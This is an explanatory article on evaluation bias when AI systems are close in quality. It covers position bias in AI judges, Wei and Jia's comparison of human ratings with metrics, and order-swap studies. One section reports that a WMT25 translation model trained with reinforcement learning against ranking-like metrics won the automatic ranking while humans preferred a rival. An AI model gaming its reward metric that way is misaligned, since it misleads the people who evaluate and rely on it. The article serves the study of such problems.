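# Evaluation bias when AI systems are close in quality

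## Why small biases matter more when systems are close

Evaluation bias is error that comes from how AI systems are compared and pushes the result in the same direction every time. A judge may favor the answer it reads first, or the longer one. The test questions may come mostly from a field in which one system happens to be strong. Such errors rarely change which system comes out ahead when one is far better, but they can decide the result when the two are nearly equal, and collecting more data does not remove them. Close comparisons are common because developers compare each new version of a model with the last, and buyers choose among the few systems at the top of a ranking.

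### From test items to a verdict

To find out which of two AI systems is better, an evaluator runs both on the same set of test items, such as sentences to translate, articles to summarise or requests to a chatbot. Human raters can then score the outputs, either by marking each one on a scale (0 to 100, say) or by reading two side by side and picking the better one.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an *automatic metric*, a program that scores outputs without a human. Many metrics measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer that a person wrote. BLEU, long a standard in machine translation, counts the short word sequences they share. BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's internal representations, which gives some credit for a good paraphrase.

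An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways of using one. The evaluator can ask the judge to pick the better of two answers or to grade a single answer, and can give it a reference solution to grade against. Comparing every pair of systems becomes laborious as their number grows (20 systems make 190 pairs), while separate grades can miss a subtle difference between two answers. Grading by machine is increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

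To decide which system is better, the evaluator averages each system's scores and subtracts one average from the other. If system A averages 71.3 and system B averages 70.9, the estimated difference is 0.4 in A's favour. With side-by-side choices, the evaluator checks whether A wins more than 50% of the comparisons. The *pairwise verdict* is the evaluator's answer to which system is better. It depends only on the sign of the estimated difference, so a lead of 0.4 gives the same verdict as a lead of 40.

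The *evaluation protocol* is the full procedure that produces that verdict: the items, the order and layout in which raters see the outputs, the instructions, the raters, and the rule for combining their scores. Any part can introduce error.

### Quality gap, bias and variance

The *quality gap* is the true difference in quality between two systems, on the inputs and by the standard one cares about. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021), a paper on natural language generation, formally defines it as the difference between two averages over infinitely many human judgments, which nobody can observe. Whether a rater's preference counts as an error depends on the standard. For example, a preference for long answers is an error if a chatbot's users want correct answers and do not mind how long they are, but not if they want long answers.

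What an evaluator actually observes is an estimate:

estimated gap = quality gap + bias + chance error

*Variance*, which describes the last term, is how much a result changes by chance from one repetition of the evaluation to the next, for example because a rater is tired one day or a few items happen to suit system B. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is an error that keeps its direction when the evaluation is repeated. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, weighing yourself on it fifty times won't remove the error.

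Averaging reduces chance error but not constant bias. If the chance error in a single comparison has standard deviation σ, roughly its typical size, some errors push the result up and others push it down, so they mostly cancel in an average of *n* independent comparisons. The variance of the average is σ²/*n*, and its square root, the *standard error*, is σ/√*n*. Four times as much data therefore halves the standard error. A constant bias *b* has the same sign and size in every comparison, so it remains *b* in the average.

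*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares sampling to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred, but a bigger spoon helps little if it hasn't. Meng warns that when a sample is biased, more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer. In polling before the 2016 US presidential election, Trump voters were very slightly underrepresented. The correlation between voting for Trump and being counted in the data was only about −0.005. Meng calculates that a bias of that size makes 2.3 million self-reported voting intentions no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people.

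The benefit of collecting more data also depends on what kind is added. Asking twenty more people to rate the same fifty items reduces the chance error from raters, but not the chance error from the choice of items. Adding judges with similar biases has a similar limit. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models a panel of twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9, and calculates that the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while its chance error falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores therefore look much more reliable than one judge's but are nearly as biased.

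### Position, presentation and sampling

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, and a similar bias occurs in elections. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, in which officials rotated the order of names from precinct to precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates received a larger share of the vote when they were listed first than in any other position. In the four-way race for governor, the top position received 27.3% of the vote, compared with the 25% expected if order had no effect. The effect is not universal. MIT Election Lab's research overview, *ballot order effects*, includes work on California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes by appearing first.

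A *presentation effect* is a change in score that comes from length, layout, format, context or test setup rather than quality. For example, an AI system's answer may score higher because of tidy headings that add nothing to its content. Ballots can have presentation effects too. In the 2000 presidential election, Palm Beach County, Florida, used a "butterfly ballot", which listed the candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Koppell and Steen note that this format appears to have influenced the outcome of the election.

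A *sampling effect* is a change in the result caused by which items, votes or system versions the evaluator includes. In 2021 a US survey on COVID-19 that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that by May the survey overstated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, with margins of error too small to see on a chart. One reason was that too few of its respondents lacked a college degree, and people without a degree were less likely to have had the vaccine. A poll that recruited about 1,000 people more carefully stayed close to the official figures. In their reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), the Facebook survey's designers accepted the overestimate and agreed that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy,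 but objected that the critics' framework leaves out errors unrelated to sampling.

Sampling can produce both chance error and bias. If an evaluator draws test items at random from the inputs that matter, the sample may still favour one system by chance, and a larger sample reduces that error. But if the pool itself favours one system, drawing more items from it does not remove the bias.

### When a bias reverses the verdict

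With enough data, the chance error nearly disappears and the estimated gap approaches the quality gap plus the bias. A constant bias therefore reverses the verdict when it works against the better system and is larger than the quality gap. The verdict stays correct if the bias favours the better system, which exaggerates its lead, or if the bias is smaller than the gap and only narrows that lead.

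An evaluation protocol biases a comparison between two systems only when it affects their scores differently. An error that raises both scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Arbuzov makes this point about leaderboards on which the same judges score every model, where general leniency cannot change the winner but favoring particular models can.

For example, in the New York primary, Koppell and Steen found that in seven of the 71 contests with a first-place advantage, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory. If one candidate had held the top spot in every precinct, name order could have decided those seven contests, but not the others, where the margin was too wide.

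The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented case. A judge compares answers from systems A and B side by side. A is slightly better, and in balanced comparisons, in which each system appears first half the time, it wins 52%. The judge also has a position bias: coming first adds 5 percentage points to a system's chance of winning, and coming second subtracts 5. A therefore wins 57% of the comparisons in which its answer comes first and 47% of those in which it comes second. Now suppose that A appears first in only 20% of the comparisons. Its expected win rate is

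0.20 × 57% + 0.80 × 47% = 49%

and B looks like the better system. Measured as A's distance from an even split, the quality gap is +2 points, and the uneven order adds a bias of −3.

With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 49% is then two standard errors below 50%, so B's lead is statistically significant by the usual test. The test correctly indicates that chance alone probably doesn't explain the departure from 50%, but it doesn't show whether the departure comes from quality or from the order of the answers.

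Repeating the calculation for evaluations of different sizes gives the following, where the last column is the probability that the verdict correctly names A:

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% interval around 49% | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 39.2% to 58.8% | about 42% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 45.9% to 52.1% | about 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 48.0% to 50.0% | about 2% |
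| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 48.7% to 49.3% | practically zero |

The evaluation with 100 comparisons is somewhat worse than a coin toss at picking the better system, and the larger ones are worse still. If A's true rate had been 60%, the same judge and lopsided order would have produced a measured rate of 57%, and A would have won. With this much imbalance, A's true rate has to exceed 53% for the evaluation to favor it.

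*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order was lopsided in the data of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second. In the invented case, if A appears first in half of the comparisons, the +5 and the −5 cancel, and the observed rate returns to 52%. Balancing the order does not reduce a preference for long answers, however, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

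### Whether the bias itself grows

The 3-point bias against A is the same size whether A's true rate is 52% or 60%, but it matters more at 52% because the gap between the systems is smaller. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any measuring instrument and needs no experiment to support it.

People often confuse the claim that small biases matter more when systems are close with the claim that judges become more biased when the answers they compare are alike. The second claim is empirical, and it could be true of one judge and false of another. Research on voting gives some reason to expect it. Koppell and Steen adopt a theory that voters with no real basis for a choice settle for the first acceptable name, and they cite earlier work that found weaker name-order effects where a cue such as a party label was available. An AI judge that cannot tell two answers apart might likewise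 choose by position. Zheng and colleagues, who tested position bias on pairs of answers from a single model, warned that their test was hard because the answers were so similar.

The first claim is about systems, whose quality gap is an average over many items, and the second is about individual answers. Two systems can be close in overall quality even if their answers to each item differ clearly in quality. A might win 52% of comparisons because it is plainly better on 52 items in every hundred and plainly worse on the other 48, as could happen if one system were good at mathematics and the other at prose. Or A and B might answer every item in nearly the same way, with A slightly better overall. If judges are swayed by position only when they cannot tell which answer is better, position bias will have little effect on the first comparison and could easily reverse the second, although the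 quality gap is the same in both.

The size of a bias depends on the unit used to measure it. Some statistical models for ranking AI systems, including the one that Katoch and colleagues use, add a position term to the difference in ability between two systems and convert the sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve. In such a model, a constant position term of 0.2 raises a system's win rate from 50% to 55% in an even match, but only from 90% to 91.7% in a lopsided one. The bias is larger in percentage points when the systems are close, even though the position term is the same. A judge with a fixed bias would therefore reverse its decisions more often on close pairs, so an experiment that finds this pattern does not by itself show that closeness makes judges more biased.

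## Human ratings against automatic metrics: the analysis by Wei and Jia

Wei and Jia treat human ratings and automatic metrics as two estimates of the quality gap between systems, and ask how often each leads to the wrong conclusion about which system is better. Researchers have usually treated human ratings as the truth and metrics as a cheap substitute. In Wei and Jia's account, human ratings are unbiased but vary a lot, while metrics are biased but vary little. When two systems are close, a metric with a small enough bias can therefore identify the better one more often than a modest number of human ratings can.

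### Quality as an expected score

Suppose a system S turns an input x into an output S(x), and a rater gives that output a score H. H varies from rater to rater and from day to day, so the quality of the system is the expected score

μ(S) = E[H(S(x))]

over all inputs and raters. The quality gap between S and a rival S′ is δ = μ(S) − μ(S′), and the right verdict is the sign of δ.

An evaluator averages *n* ratings of each system. If the ratings are independent draws from the right inputs and the right pool of raters, the averages centre on μ(S) and μ(S′), so the estimated gap is unbiased however small *n* is. This holds by definition, because the average opinion of that pool is the standard. A metric's average centres on a different number, the mean score the metric would give over an unlimited number of the system's outputs.

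Wei and Jia judge metrics by how well they identify the better of two systems, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) had proposed in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Researchers had mostly reported the correlation between metric scores and human scores across systems, but Mathur and colleagues showed that this correlation is highly sensitive to outliers. For example, ten translation systems might be nearly equal in quality while an eleventh produces gibberish. A metric that orders the ten at random but scores the eleventh far below them will still correlate strongly with the human scores, although it is useless for choosing among the ten.

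### Splitting the observed error

The obvious test of a metric is to count how often its verdict differs from the human one. Part of that disagreement is chance, however. A human evaluation with a limited number of ratings sometimes names the wrong system, and so does a metric on a small test set. Wei and Jia separate these effects with a decomposition that Pedro Domingos published in 2000. It compares everything with two fixed verdicts for each pair of systems: the true one, and the metric's *main prediction*, which is the verdict the metric would settle on with an unlimited test set. Then

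observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- *Noise* is the probability that a human evaluation gives the wrong verdict.
- *Bias* is 0 if the metric's main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong.
- *Variance* is the probability that the metric, on a test set of the actual size, departs from its main prediction.
- c₀ equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the metric's verdict is right. It is near zero for a metric that is close to guessing, because mistakes in the human verdicts then help it about as often as they hurt it.
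- c₁ is +1 if the main prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. Chance fluctuation makes a metric that is right on average less accurate, but it occasionally rescues one that is wrong on average.

Suppose human evaluations pick the wrong system in a pair 10% of the time. The metric's main prediction is right, but its prediction on a test set of the actual size differs from the main one 20% of the time. Then p is 0.8, c₀ is 0.6, and the observed error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.26. If the humans and the metric err independently, counting the cases directly gives the same total, because only the humans are wrong in 8% of cases and only the metric is wrong in 18%. If the metric's main prediction is wrong and its predictions still differ from the main one 20% of the time, p is 0.2 and the observed error is −0.06 + 1 − 0.20 = 0.74.

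The bias term in this formula is narrower than the usual statistical bias. A metric that always understates the better system's lead by half a point has a statistical bias of −0.5, but its bias term is 0 as long as the true lead exceeds half a point. Averaged over many pairs, the bias term is the share of pairs that the metric would rank wrongly even with unlimited data.

### The bootstrap

Measuring these probabilities directly would mean repeating rating campaigns thousands of times, so Wei and Jia use the *bootstrap*, which imitates repetition by resampling existing data. If a system has 1,500 ratings, a program draws 1,500 from them at random with replacement, so some ratings appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the other systems, recomputes the human averages and the metric scores, and records both verdicts. Wei and Jia ran 10,000 rounds, enough to estimate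 each probability to within 0.001. They treat the most common verdict from the resampled human ratings as the true one.

Resampling can only reproduce variation already in the data. If every rater marked down a certain style of translation, the resampled ratings would contain the same bias, and the calculation would not detect it. When two systems are very close, the original ratings may also have favoured the worse one by chance, and the wrong verdict would then serve as the bootstrap's reference.

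### Results for translation and summarisation

The translation data come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions where teams translate the same texts. Wei and Jia used the results for translation into English from 2016 to 2019. These cover 261 systems, which form 1,324 pairs within the same year and language. Each system had between about 1,300 and 5,600 human ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. The summarisation data, SummEval, contain 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, which form 136 pairs. Three experts rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

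| Data | Method | Observed error | Noise part | Bias part | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Human ratings | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| Translation | chrF | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Summarisation | Human ratings | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
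| Summarisation | BERTScore | 0.330 | −0.004 | 0.338 | −0.004 |

(chrF counts shared character sequences, and ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, counts shared word sequences.)

BERTScore disagreed with the human verdict on 10.2% of translation pairs, and bias accounts for 8.6 of those percentage points. For ROUGE on summaries, bias accounts for nearly all of the 29.6% disagreement. Running either metric on more outputs would barely reduce the disagreement. The zeros in the human rows are an assumption of the simulation.

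The human evaluations of translation had a true error of 4.7% when all their ratings were used, compared with 8.6% for BERTScore. But human error rises as the number of ratings falls, and Wei and Jia calculate that BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human ratings per system. An evaluator with only 200 ratings per system would have done better, averaged over all those pairs, to use the metric. For summaries, no metric came close to the experts' accuracy at any number of ratings. That result comes from only 17 summarisers. Each appears in 16 of the 136 pairs, so a metric that scores one of them very inaccurately can get many pairs wrong at once.

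### The perfect annotator

Raters are only one source of chance error. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and the evaluator sees only a sample of them. To find out how much error would remain without any disagreement among raters, Wei and Jia imagine a *perfect annotator*, who always gives an output its expected score, the average over endless raters. The variance of a single ordinary rating then splits in two:

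variance of a rating = variance of the outputs' expected scores + average variance among ratings of the same output

They estimated the last term from outputs that people had rated more than once. In the 2019 data, single ratings had a standard deviation of 28.81 points, and disagreement among ratings of the same output had a standard deviation of 21.42. The squares of these standard deviations add (830 = 459 + 371), which leaves 19.27 for the perfect annotator. The ratio of 830 to 371 is 2.24, so 224 ordinary ratings are equivalent to about 100 perfect ones. In the earlier years the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. BERTScore's 600 ordinary ratings correspond to about 300 perfect ones.

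The "perfect" annotator is free only of chance error. Wei and Jia describe this annotator as a noiseless crowdworker, whose tastes may still differ from a professional linguist's.

### How many ratings a close pair needs

A *power analysis* calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Wei and Jia base theirs on the perfect annotator, which makes it optimistic, and ask for a 5% false positive rate and a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. For two separate samples of equal size, the standard formula gives

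n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 1.645)² / δ²

ratings per system. With σ = 19.27 and a gap of 1 point, that is about 9,650, in line with the paper's figure of at least 10,000. The paper's power table labels 19.27 a variance, but it must be a standard deviation. An appendix derives it by taking a square root, and a variance of 19.27 would lower the requirement to about 500.

In 2019 the top five Chinese–English systems were within 3 points of one another. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a 3-point difference requires about 1,070 perfect ratings per system and a half-point difference about 38,600. With ordinary raters, each figure more than doubles.

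These numbers are for finding a statistically significant difference. Picking the system that is probably better takes fewer ratings. Under the same assumptions, about 1,200 perfect ratings per system would identify the better of two systems one point apart 90% of the time. The formula also assumes that the two samples of ratings are unrelated. If both systems translate the same texts, a hard text lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them largely cancels. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a paired test, which compares two systems' scores on the same texts. With about 412 annotations per system, they found a significant difference between the top two English–Serbian systems, whose average scores were 1.7 points apart.

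### Whether metrics win on close pairs

Metrics reach significance far more easily than human ratings do. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which the human ratings did not. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, that a lead of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU. A lead must reach 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings would confirm it with a significant difference. Even a significant lead on a metric may come from the metric's bias.

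Wei and Jia name a small quality difference as one of two settings in which metrics outperform humans, the other being a small number of ratings. A short calculation shows what this requires. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution, and put the metric on the same scale as the human scores. Let δ be the better system's true lead, b the metric's bias (negative if it favours the worse system), and σ_H and σ_M the standard errors of the human and metric estimates. The probability of a wrong verdict is

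humans: Φ(−δ/σ_H)

metric: Φ(−(δ + b)/σ_M)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table uses invented values, σ_H = 2 and σ_M = 0.3, and not results from the paper.

| True gap δ | Humans wrong | Metric wrong, b = −0.5 | Metric wrong, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 31% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 16% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

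At a gap of 1, the metric is either much better or much worse than the humans, depending on its bias. The columns show that a metric with a fixed bias against the better system beats the humans on wider gaps and loses to them on narrower ones. With b = −0.5, it needs a gap of about 0.6 to beat them, and with b = −1.5, a gap of about 1.8.

An evaluator rarely knows whether a metric's bias favors the better system. Suppose that across many pairs the biases are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and are unrelated to which system is better. The metric's average error rate is then Φ(−δ/√(σ_M² + τ²)), which is lower than the humans' whenever σ_M² + τ² is smaller than σ_H². This condition does not depend on the gap δ, so a metric whose biases are typically small beats this number of human ratings at every gap. At a gap of 1, the metric errs 4% of the time if τ is 0.5, 26%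 if τ is 1.5 and 37% if τ is 3, against 31% for the humans. The advantage hardly matters when the gap is wide, because both are then almost always right.

So closeness gives metrics an advantage only if their bias is also smaller for close pairs. That is plausible in an ablation study, in which a developer removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. The two versions share most of the traits that a metric wrongly rewards or penalises, so most of the bias cancels. Wei and Jia have such studies in mind when they write that metrics may be the only available insight. It is less plausible for systems from different teams that reach similar quality in different ways. Wei and Jia report no separate accuracy for metrics on close pairs, and their data could hardly settle the question, because the human verdicts used as the truth are least reliable for those pairs.

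### Whose ratings count as unbiased

Wei and Jia's first caveat is that their analysis assumes human ratings are unbiased. The WMT ratings came from crowdworkers and researchers, who rated how adequately a translation expressed the meaning of a reference. An earlier WMT edition also asked about grammaticality, and the two questions produced different rankings. Professional linguists score differently from crowdworkers, partly because they are more sensitive to linguistic detail. Wei and Jia discuss a 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues in which metrics agreed with linguists better than crowdworkers did. That study assumes the linguists are unbiased, whereas Wei and Jia assume this of the crowdworkers.

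*Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), which Wei co-wrote, had already reported major discrepancies between metric and human scores in that year's competition and explored whether metrics could help find incorrect human ratings. For one pair of systems, most metrics contradicted the crowdworkers' ratings. The organisers had linguists rate the translations again, and the new ratings agreed with the metrics.

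Wei and Jia suggest chance as an explanation, since unbiased ratings with high variance can easily favor the wrong system when the quality gap is small. The re-evaluation does not establish this, because it replaced the crowdworkers with linguists as well as collecting new ratings. The crowdworkers may have shared a bias that the linguists lacked, in which case hiring more crowdworkers would not have corrected the verdict. A second round with new crowdworkers would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

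### Human raters in the metric rankings

Metrics have improved since 2021, and a newer comparison ranks people and metrics together. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, collected seven WMT-style test sets in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. They took one group's ratings as the standard and scored the other groups and the metrics on how well they agreed with it. No rater belonged to two groups, because shared raters would have inflated the agreement. For their main rankings, they took the standard from MQM, a protocol in which experienced annotators mark each error and its severity. Their findings held when they used other groups as the standard, including some that used different protocols.

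One of their measures, *soft pairwise accuracy*, compares verdicts on pairs of systems and gives partial credit based on how closely their statistical certainty matches. On English–German translations from 2020, another MQM group scored 96.5%, ahead of the trained metric BLEURT at 86.8%. On English–Spanish in 2024, however, the metric CometKiwi-XXL scored 86.1%, ahead of a human group at 80.1%. Human groups also differed widely on English–German translations from 2022, where one that used a simpler rating scale scored 66.6% and two MQM groups scored above 92%.

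Proietti and colleagues think it premature to conclude that metrics have reached human level. One of their test sets had only 145 segments that every group had rated. The test sets may also have been so easy to translate that the systems' outputs differed only in small points of fluency. On the 2024 set, a metric that judges fluency from the translation alone did about as well as the human group.

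Their larger worry is that a metric trained on MQM ratings may agree with the standard because it reproduces the habits of MQM annotators, including their mistakes. A group using another protocol could then be closer to the true quality gap and still rank lower. The design also has the same noise problem as Wei and Jia's decomposition, because the standard is itself a finite set of ratings.

AI judges can show the same low variance as older metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models, compared its judge, TransRubric, with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. It measured the spread of ten scores for each translation and found the judge far more consistent than the people. This consistency rules out only chance error, since even a judge that gave every translation 80 points would have no spread.

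### When developers optimise for the metric

In Wei and Jia's data, the metrics' biases were a by-product of how the metrics worked. Developers can also create bias by building a system around a metric. A common technique is *re-ranking*, in which a system drafts several translations of a sentence, scores each with a metric and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a system drafts ten equally good translations of each sentence, and the metric's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of one point. If the system picks the draft with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Because this happens on every sentence, the errors don't cancel out, and the system's overall score is biased upward. Using a different metric for the final evaluation reduces this bias only to the extent that its errors are unrelated to the first metric's. If the two metrics'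 errors correlate at 0.6, about 0.9 of a point remains.

In August 2025, WMT's organisers published an automatic ranking, AutoRank, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), and warned that it might favour systems that use re-ranking. For most languages, AutoRank averaged five scores, two from AI judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from metrics trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers hoped that a mixture would be harder to exploit, but noted that the trained metrics correlate highly with one another and that some teams had used the same AI-judge method in training.

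The official human ranking followed in November. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, had come first in AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in the human ratings for 14 of the 16. Between these two systems, the one with the better AutoRank has the lower average human score in 13 language pairs. The table shows six of the 16 pairs, including one where the two measures agree. An AutoRank of 1 is best, while higher is better for human scores.

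| Language pair | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

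Some of these differences in human ratings are small, and the Italian one is not statistically significant. But the Icelandic one is 14 points, so the metrics' bias was large enough to reverse the ranking of systems that were far apart in quality.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain the discrepancy. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward came from a larger version of one of AutoRank's trained metrics and from an AI judge of the kind AutoRank uses. The separate scores fit this explanation. In Czech, Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics and the overall average put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini, while the GPT-4.1 judge and the human raters put Gemini ahead.

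The Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and some metrics do not check which language or dialect a translation is in. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could pick out translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, a second annotator reached 98% for Egyptian Arabic and the best metrics reached 84%. For Icelandic, however, GPT-4.1 did better than the second annotator, with 54% against 46%.

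Lavie and colleagues also recalculated each metric's agreement with human verdicts after removing the translation systems that developers might have tuned to metrics. The agreement of COMET-22, a popular trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of BLEU and the GPT-4.1 judge hardly changed. A trained metric that takes only the translation as input, not the source, gained the most, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. Developers probably didn't tune systems to that metric directly, so tuned systems may exploit features that many trained metrics reward, such as fluency. However, removing systems also changes which pairs are left to compare.

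The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, because they could not afford human ratings for all of them. For the rest, the automatic rank stood as the official result. For 2026, the organisers changed this, promising in the rules on WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) page that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every submitted system, except for obviously broken ones and, if there were too many entries, perhaps some of the weakest.

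## Order-swap experiments with AI judges

Position bias is easier to measure than most errors, because an evaluator can reverse the order of two answers without changing either one. In an *order swap*, an AI judge compares answers A and B twice, once with A first and once with B first. If it picks A both times, its verdict is consistent. If it picks whichever answer comes first, it chooses A once and B once, so its verdict depends on the order.

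The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same position in both orders. *Position consistency* is the share in which it reaches the same verdict in both orders. The two add up to 100% if the judge must name a winner. If it can also declare a tie, a win in one order can become a tie in the other, and studies differ in how they count such cases.

### A model of the order swap

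Let d be the quality gap between two answers, positive if A is better, and let β be the pull of the first position. Suppose A wins with probability

A first: σ(d + β)

A second: σ(d − β)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve that ranking models use, with σ(0) = 50%. A is the favourite whenever the number in brackets is positive. If |d| is larger than |β|, both numbers have the same sign as d, so the judge favours the better answer in either order. If |β| is larger, the two numbers have opposite signs, and the favourite changes with the order.

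The table shows the formula's results for a close pair and a lopsided one, both with β = 1. The flip rates are calculated as if the judge's two verdicts were separate random draws.

| Gap d | A wins when first | A wins when second | Flip rate | Flip rate if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76.9% | 31.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 13% | 9% |

The judge has the same bias in both rows, but the order determines the favourite only in the first. The last column shows why a high flip rate is not enough to establish position bias. On a close pair, an unbiased judge chooses almost at random, so it flips about half the time. The direction of the flips is more informative. At d = 0.2, the biased judge picks the first position twice in 53% of pairs and the second position twice in only 7%, while the unbiased judge does each in 25%.

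A judge's *temperature* controls how much its output varies between runs, and evaluators can remove most of the randomness by setting it to zero. A judge that always gave its more likely verdict would flip on exactly the pairs whose quality gap, |d|, is smaller than its bias, |β|, so its flip rate would equal the share of such pairs.

### GPT-4 and the first position

In an early order-swap test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30% and favoured whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

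Claude-v1's preference depended partly on the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", which the prompt used to label the answers. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the judge's consistency rose to 56%. In the cases where its verdict still flipped with the order, it mostly favoured the second answer.

One model wrote both sets of answers, so the "systems" did not differ in quality. If the evaluators had always put the same set first and asked GPT-4 only once per question, that set could have won as much as 62.5% of the comparisons (the 30%, plus half of the consistent 65%).

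Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on three pairs of different models. It was consistent on 67.5% of questions when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model without chat training. Each pair had 80 questions, so the first two results differ by only five questions, which could easily be due to chance. The third is clearly higher, as expected when the gap in quality is much larger than the bias.

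### How well the quality gap predicts flips

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024; final version November 2025) draws on over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 chatbots with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, the judges compared ten models' work with a human's.

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of MT-Bench pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23%. To check whether chance explained the changed verdicts, the researchers gave each judge some questions three times with the answers in the same order. The more capable judges usually gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time, and the best did so more than 95% of the time, so most of their changed verdicts came from the order.

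Shi and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts:

overall win rate = (wins in both orders + ½ × (ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs

quality gap = |overall win rate − ½|

Consistency rose with this gap for every judge. The researchers then used a regression to predict consistency from the gap, the judge, the competing model, the type of task and the length of the texts, and removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. On MT-Bench, removing the gap increased the unexplained variation by 25%, and so did removing the judge. On DevBench, the increases were 24% for the gap and 153% for the judge. The gap is a strong predictor, but on some tasks the choice of judge matters far more. Length had hardly any effect on consistency.

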